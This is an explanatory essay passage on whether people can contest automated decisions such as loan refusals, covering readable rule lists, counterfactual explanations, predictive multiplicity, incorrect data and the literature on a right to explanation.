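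Angelino and colleagues also used CORELS to predict which people frisked by New York police would have a weapon. One of the resulting rule lists begins "if the location is the transit authority, then predict a weapon". Only about 5% of the people in the data had a weapon. The records cover only people whom officers had already chosen to frisk, so the rule might partly reflect transit officers being more selective about whom they frisked. Angelino and colleagues do not recommend using the list. If a police force used it, passengers would know exactly why officers were searching them but would still have good reason to object.

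Readable scores have had this problem for a long time. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess devised a scorecard to predict which prisoners were likely to violate parole. Anyone could add up the points. As Rudin recounts, being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant" counted against a prisoner.

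## Does seeing the rule help a person overturn the decision?

If Ana's lender tells her its whole rule, she can use it to plan another application. But if the lender recorded all five facts correctly, the rule alone gives her no reason to demand that the lender reverse its refusal.

### Contestation, recourse and justification

Contestation means challenging a past decision as wrong. Recourse means changing one's circumstances to get a different decision later, for example by paying off debts. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish both from justification, which concerns whether anyone should use the system at all. Justification depends on how the system treats everyone it assesses. The system's developers and operators have to supply the evidence for it, whereas in contestation the person who was refused has to find the error.

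According to Freiesleben and colleagues, a loan applicant who seeks recourse accepts that the refusal was correct. She agrees that she would probably not have repaid the loan, and she wants to become someone who would. An applicant who contests the refusal maintains that she would have repaid it.

Seeking recourse and contesting a decision require different information. "With a permanent job, you would have got the loan" is useful for recourse. "If you were ten years younger, you would have got the loan" doesn't help the applicant plan, but it may be evidence of unlawful discrimination. Huang and Grote conclude that no single counterfactual explanation can be expected to serve both purposes, because the features a lender may not use tend to be those people cannot change.

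### Rules that people can read but not judge

Bayamlıoğlu ends his 2018 proposal with questions for anyone who wants to contest a decision:

- Do the training data represent this person, and if not, how much does the difference matter?
- Can the operator give legally, ethically and socially acceptable reasons for the consequences?
- Does the operator use the results for the system's declared purpose?
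- Does the person know how to contest the decision, and who is liable if the operator is not transparent enough?

He argues that the decision may be unlawful or ethically questionable if the people responsible cannot meet these requirements. The rule "at least three of five" answers none of the questions. Ana would still have to ask how many past borrowers resembled her, why three facts are enough but two are not, and where to send a complaint.

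In a later article, *The right to contest automated decisions under the General Data Protection Regulation* (2022), Bayamlıoğlu treats contesting a decision as the core remedy and uses it to determine what operators should disclose. He adds that technical complexity and commercial interests limit what operators can explain directly to the person, so he also wants institutions to oversee and examine the systems.

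People may be able to read a rule and still not understand why it should work. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, call such a model nonintuitive. They call a model inscrutable if its rules are too numerous, complex and interdependent for people to follow. One study found that employees stayed longer in their jobs if they had installed a web browser that did not come with their computer. An employer could turn this into a one-line hiring rule. The company's chief analytics officer suggested that such people make active, informed choices. But if the study had found the opposite, he could have said that people who reject the default browser also tend to quit their jobs.

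Sometimes experts can recognise a bad rule at once. A model trained on hospital records linked asthma to a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because asthma patients went to hospital earlier and received more intensive care, but doctors could see that it would be dangerous to treat them as low-risk. Selbst and Barocas ask what would have happened if the model had instead linked the risk to skin cancer. Doctors might not have known whether the link was a mistake or a discovery. Machine learning is valuable largely because it finds patterns people would not expect, and intuition is least helpful for judging those.

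Intuition can also make a false story convincing. Researchers found that a model for telling wolves from huskies relied on snow in the background of the photographs. While writing their article, Selbst and Barocas disagreed about which animal had been in the snow, until they checked. They concluded that the story would have been just as compelling with the animals swapped.

Their remedy is for developers to document how they built the model, including the options they rejected, so that a reviewer can ask "Why are these the rules?" A table of past repayments might be more useful to Ana than the rule. If 85% of borrowers with only one of the five facts had repaid, and the lender requires an 80% chance of repayment, she could argue that the rule contradicts the lender's own policy.

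### Errors in the neighbourhood

Freiesleben and colleagues examine what someone can prove by comparing an explanation with common sense. They judge a lender by its own aim of lending to people who will repay, and set aside objections to that aim. Let x be a person's features, p(x) the true probability that someone with those features repays, and τ the lender's threshold. The lender does not know p(x), so it uses a model's estimate. This setup gives four levels of contestability, with the strongest grounds at the top.

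| Level | What is wrong |
|---|---|
| normative contestability | the decision misjudges the person, for example by refusing someone who would have repaid |
| epistemic contestability | the decision is wrong given the person's true features, for example a refusal although p(x) > τ |
| "somewhere contestability" | the model decides wrongly about some case with similar features |
| "somewhere inaccuracy" | the model's estimate is wrong for some similar case, even if the decision is right |

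One of the top two levels can apply without the other. For example, a lender may refuse an applicant because all the evidence is against her, when she would have repaid the loan after winning the lottery. The refusal misjudged her, but nobody could have shown that at the time. Only the top two levels give a lender reason to reverse a decision, and Freiesleben and colleagues argue that common explanations reach only the bottom two.

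A decision tree trained on 800 German credit records refused one person who had asked for 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382. If these nearly identical applications deserve the same decision, one of the two decisions must be wrong, but it could be the approval.

A simplified version of their counterexample shows how. Suppose applicants differ only in a feature x, which equals their true probability of repayment, and the lender's approval threshold is 50%. When x is below 0.5, the model estimates that probability as 2x. An applicant at 0.20 gets an estimate of 40%, and the lender rightly refuses her. At 0.26 the estimate is 52%, so the lender would approve someone whose true chance is only 26%. The counterfactual exposes a real error, but correcting it would not get the first applicant a loan.

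LIME's weighted-sum approximation gave the requested amount a positive weight for the same German applicant, so asking for more money seemed to help. Most people would expect it to hurt. If that expectation is right and the approximation is close enough, some of the model's estimates for similar applicants must be wrong. Every decision could still be correct. Suppose that within a group of similar applicants, the true chance of repayment rises from 51% to 69% as some feature increases, while the model's estimate falls from 98% to 62%. With a threshold of 50%, the lender correctly approves them all, because both the true chance and the estimate stay above the threshold.

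An Anchor can conflict with a belief that certain facts are sufficient for a decision. Under one Anchor in the German data, loans longer than 31.5 months were refused to people in the lowest categories of current-account status. Freiesleben and colleagues compared it with the belief that lenders should approve long loans to people with enough savings. The Anchor covered 83 training cases and the belief covered 29, with ten falling under both. They conclude that such a conflict shows only that there is an error nearby. But in the counterexample they use to prove this, the sound belief does not cover the person who received the decision. If it did cover her, and really had no exceptions, the refusal itself would be wrong. Proving that a belief has no exceptions is hard, since heavy debts, for instance, might outweigh savings.

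Common sense may also be mistaken. A lender can treat applicants aged 17 and 18 differently for good legal reasons, and very high incomes sometimes come from irregular work. The German example came from a tree that the researchers deliberately allowed to overfit, which means it could learn chance patterns in its training data. It was right in 68% of test cases, while approving everyone would have been right in about 70%. A lender's real model may produce such absurd counterfactuals less often.

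### Seven refusals and three approvals

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three stronger grounds for contesting a decision: predictive multiplicity, incorrect data and overlooked evidence. Predictive multiplicity means that equally good models give different predictions for the same person. Some of the choices developers make in building a model, such as the random starting point of training, are arbitrary. A different arbitrary choice could have produced a model that is just as accurate overall but approves Ana.

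Suppose the lender trains ten such models, and seven refuse her while three approve her. Given her features and the threshold, only one decision is correct. If it is refusal, three models are wrong. If it is approval, seven are wrong. At least three in ten are therefore wrong about her, whatever the truth is:

P(a randomly chosen model is wrong about her) ≥ min(share approving, share refusing) = min(0.3, 0.7) = 0.3.

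The bound is highest, at 0.5, when the models split evenly. It holds only if the recorded features are correct and the lender's model is a random draw from the same process, with no good reason to think it better than the others. If the lender chose it because it had worked best for people like Ana, the bound does not apply. Ten models also give only a rough estimate, which tends to be too low. If exactly half of all possible models would approve her, estimates from samples of ten would average 0.38 instead of 0.5.

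The 30% figure is a lower bound on the chance that a randomly chosen model is wrong, before anyone knows which decision it gives. It does not mean that Ana's refusal has at least a 30% chance of being wrong. Suppose that whenever the models split seven to three, the majority is right 90% of the time. A randomly chosen model is then wrong in 34% of such cases (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7), but a refusal by the majority is wrong in only 10%. If all ten models refuse her, the bound is zero, but they may all have learned the same mistake from the same data.

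A seven-to-three split therefore seems a good reason for someone to review Ana's case, but not to reverse the decision automatically, since most of the equally good models give the same decision. The spread of the estimates would help the reviewer. If the threshold is 80% and the estimates run from 78% to 82%, Ana is a borderline case. If they run from 40% to 95%, the models give very different estimates for people like her, and more information could settle the matter.

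Freiesleben and colleagues want lenders to tell people how much the models disagree about them. The lender should sample the models at random and without regard to the person's features, since otherwise it could pick models that agree with its decision. This would cost money, because each model would have to meet the same standards of fairness and accountability. But nobody would have to read a rule, so the lender could use ten unreadable networks.

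### Incorrect data and overlooked evidence

A visible rule is most helpful when the data are wrong. A lender's file on an applicant may contain a duplicate credit entry, or a court record that belongs to someone else with the same name. If the lender's own model would have approved the application given the correct facts, the lender can defend the refusal only by questioning its model.

If the lender corrected only the debt that Ana has already paid off, she would have two facts in her favor, and it would still refuse her. If the missed payment was also the bank's mistake, she has three and a very strong case. If she can see the rule, she can work this out before she writes a letter. Otherwise, she needs what Freiesleben and colleagues call "what-if" access, which lets her enter corrected facts and see the model's output.

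An applicant must also know what the lender has recorded about her. Huang and Grote describe Aisha, an invented mortgage applicant whose bank has miscalculated her debt-to-income ratio. A counterfactual might mention a ratio she knows she already meets, which would reveal the mistake, but it might just as easily mention something else. Huang and Grote recommend that the bank simply ask her to check her record.

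The remaining ground for contesting the decision is evidence that the model never considered. A student accused of cheating can show her professor handwritten notes and earlier drafts, and a reasonable professor will take them into account. Ana could similarly send the lender a hospital letter explaining why she missed work and then missed a payment. She can see from the rule that the lender has no field for illness, but not how much the letter should count. The lender has no model that includes such letters either, so Freiesleben and colleagues expect the two sides to negotiate, and Ana would have to explain why her evidence changes the probability enough to overturn the decision.

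They support this argument with a proof that extra evidence never raises the expected number of wrong decisions, provided the lender's estimates are as good as the evidence allows. This holds when the lender approves anyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying. With other thresholds, the expected number of errors can rise, although their expected cost cannot. Suppose 100 applicants each have an 81% chance of repaying, and the lender requires 80% because one default costs as much as four lost customers. It approves them all and can expect 19 defaults, which cost as much as 76 lost customers. New evidence then shows that 50 of them have a 90% chance and the other 50 have a 72% chance, so the lender refuses the second group. It can now expect 5 defaults and 36 refusals of people who would have repaid. The expected number of errors rises from 19 to 41, but their cost falls from the equivalent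 of 76 lost customers to 56. More evidence therefore helps the lender on average, but it can leave more people who would have repaid without a loan.

### Enough evidence for a review

Huang and Grote distinguish evidence that is sufficient to overturn a decision from evidence that is sufficient to trigger a review, and they require only the latter for contestability. The person has to show "a serious possibility of error". By this standard, the German applicant who was refused, but would have been approved if they had asked for slightly more money, has a reasonable claim to a review, even though the approval may be the wrong decision.

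The main example is Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder who applied for low-skill service jobs. The hiring algorithm used personality tests. Suppose a better test score would have got him an interview. This counterfactual would show that the test mattered, but Behm would still have to show that his illness had lowered his score and was irrelevant to the work. He had reports from earlier jobs to support him. Another applicant with the same score could receive the same counterfactual and have no case.

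In an invented example, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, is at high risk of chronic fatigue but would not be if he ate meat. The pattern is sensible because vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a condition that usually leaves patients with too much iron. He can see from the counterfactual which pattern the model applied, and his diagnosis gives him a reason to think he is an exception, but he needs to know a good deal about iron to connect the two.

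Whoever chooses the counterfactual can steer people away from such arguments. An employer could truthfully tell a rejected black woman that another year of experience would have got her an interview, and leave out that being a white man would have too. Testing race and sex separately might not reveal this, because the model might also reject white women and black men with her qualifications. With two inadmissible features there are three combinations to test, and with five there are 31.

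Huang and Grote therefore propose that people choose their own questions and put a limited number of them to the model. The limit is needed because unlimited queries could let someone reconstruct the model or infer private information about others. Suppose Ana may ask four questions and uses them to change each of her missing facts separately. Every answer is "refused", so she might conclude that none of these facts matters. But a fifth question that changed two facts at once would have returned "approved". Selbst and Barocas had similarly warned that people who experiment with a complex model will settle on the simplest explanation that fits the few results they see.

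Huang and Grote suggest that case workers who know the model, the law and earlier disputes could help people ask better questions. A case worker who heard about Behm's illness could have told him to ask about the personality test. Employing case workers would be expensive, and Huang and Grote leave open how much cost is tolerable. If the lender published its rule, Ana could find out what had counted against her without asking questions or consulting a case worker. Asking questions with a case worker's help may be her best chance of finding out when nobody can summarise the model.

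### The comparison with human decision-makers

A loan officer who refuses Ana on a hunch may later give her reasons that had little to do with the refusal. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, worry that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent people are. Psychological research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues offers some support. They think people wrongly believe they understand how others decide, as Young (2022) reported for the British Psychological Society.

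Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, see no good reason to demand more justification for automated decisions than for other policies based on social and natural science. They accept that an explanation is sometimes the only way to catch an unjustified decision about one person, but they consider such cases too rare to support a general right to explanation. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, argues that the explanations people have good reason to want are difficult, if not impossible, to extract from automated systems. Edwards and Veale (2017), in *Slave to the Algorithm*, fear a "transparency fallacy" and place more hope in other parts of the GDPR, such as impact assessments and certification.

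Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, replies that even if people and models are equally opaque, they may not be equally safe. Human thinking is hidden, but it is fairly uniform, and we have long experience of how it goes wrong. Models differ widely and change quickly, and their discrimination may take new forms and be hidden in new ways. This is a good argument for testing models more thoroughly than people, but a weaker one for giving Ana an explanation, since an auditor might find the discrimination without her.

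Another reply is to demand more of human decision-makers too. Vredenburgh, in *The Right to Explanation*, bases the right on people's interest in speaking up for themselves in an informed way, and also applies the argument to opaque human bureaucracies. Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023), in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, appeal to a duty to give people proper consideration. On that view, a loan officer who refuses to hear about Ana's operation presumably wrongs her in much the same way as software with no field for illness.

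The law sometimes treats human and automated decisions alike. In the United States, for example, lenders must give reasons for refusing credit whether a person or a program made the decision. The grounds that Freiesleben and colleagues propose also suit human decisions. A loan officer can misread a file or ignore a letter, and asking equally qualified colleagues for a second opinion is much like comparing equally good models. The main difference is that running an application through ten trained models costs far less than having ten loan officers read it.

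### What people ask for

In 2019 the Australian government asked for comments on proposed ethical principles for AI, one of which was that people should be able to challenge an algorithm's use or output. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, analysed the 65 published submissions that discussed this or related ideas such as appeals and compensation. Submitters disagreed about what contestability is, but agreed that it should protect individuals. They generally envisaged the same processes as for human decisions, and asked for clear policies on what people can contest and for an accessible process. Most submissions came from universities and companies, so they are weak evidence of what refused applicants want.

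Lyons and colleagues describe a survey by Myers West of 519 social media users who had dealt with content moderation, some of it automated. Some platforms offered no review. Many of the 230 users who appealed had trouble with the process. Platforms often gave no instructions for starting an appeal, and some users complained that they never received a response. Lyons and colleagues also cite reports that American states using algorithms had failed to tell people that a decision had been made, to explain it adequately, or to say how to appeal.

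These findings are relevant to the last of Bayamlıoğlu's questions, whether people know how to contest a decision. They do not show whether a better explanation would have changed the result of any appeal. A lender could test this by giving full explanations to a random half of the people it refuses and brief notices to the rest, then comparing the two groups by how many people appeal and how many refusals independent reviewers overturn.
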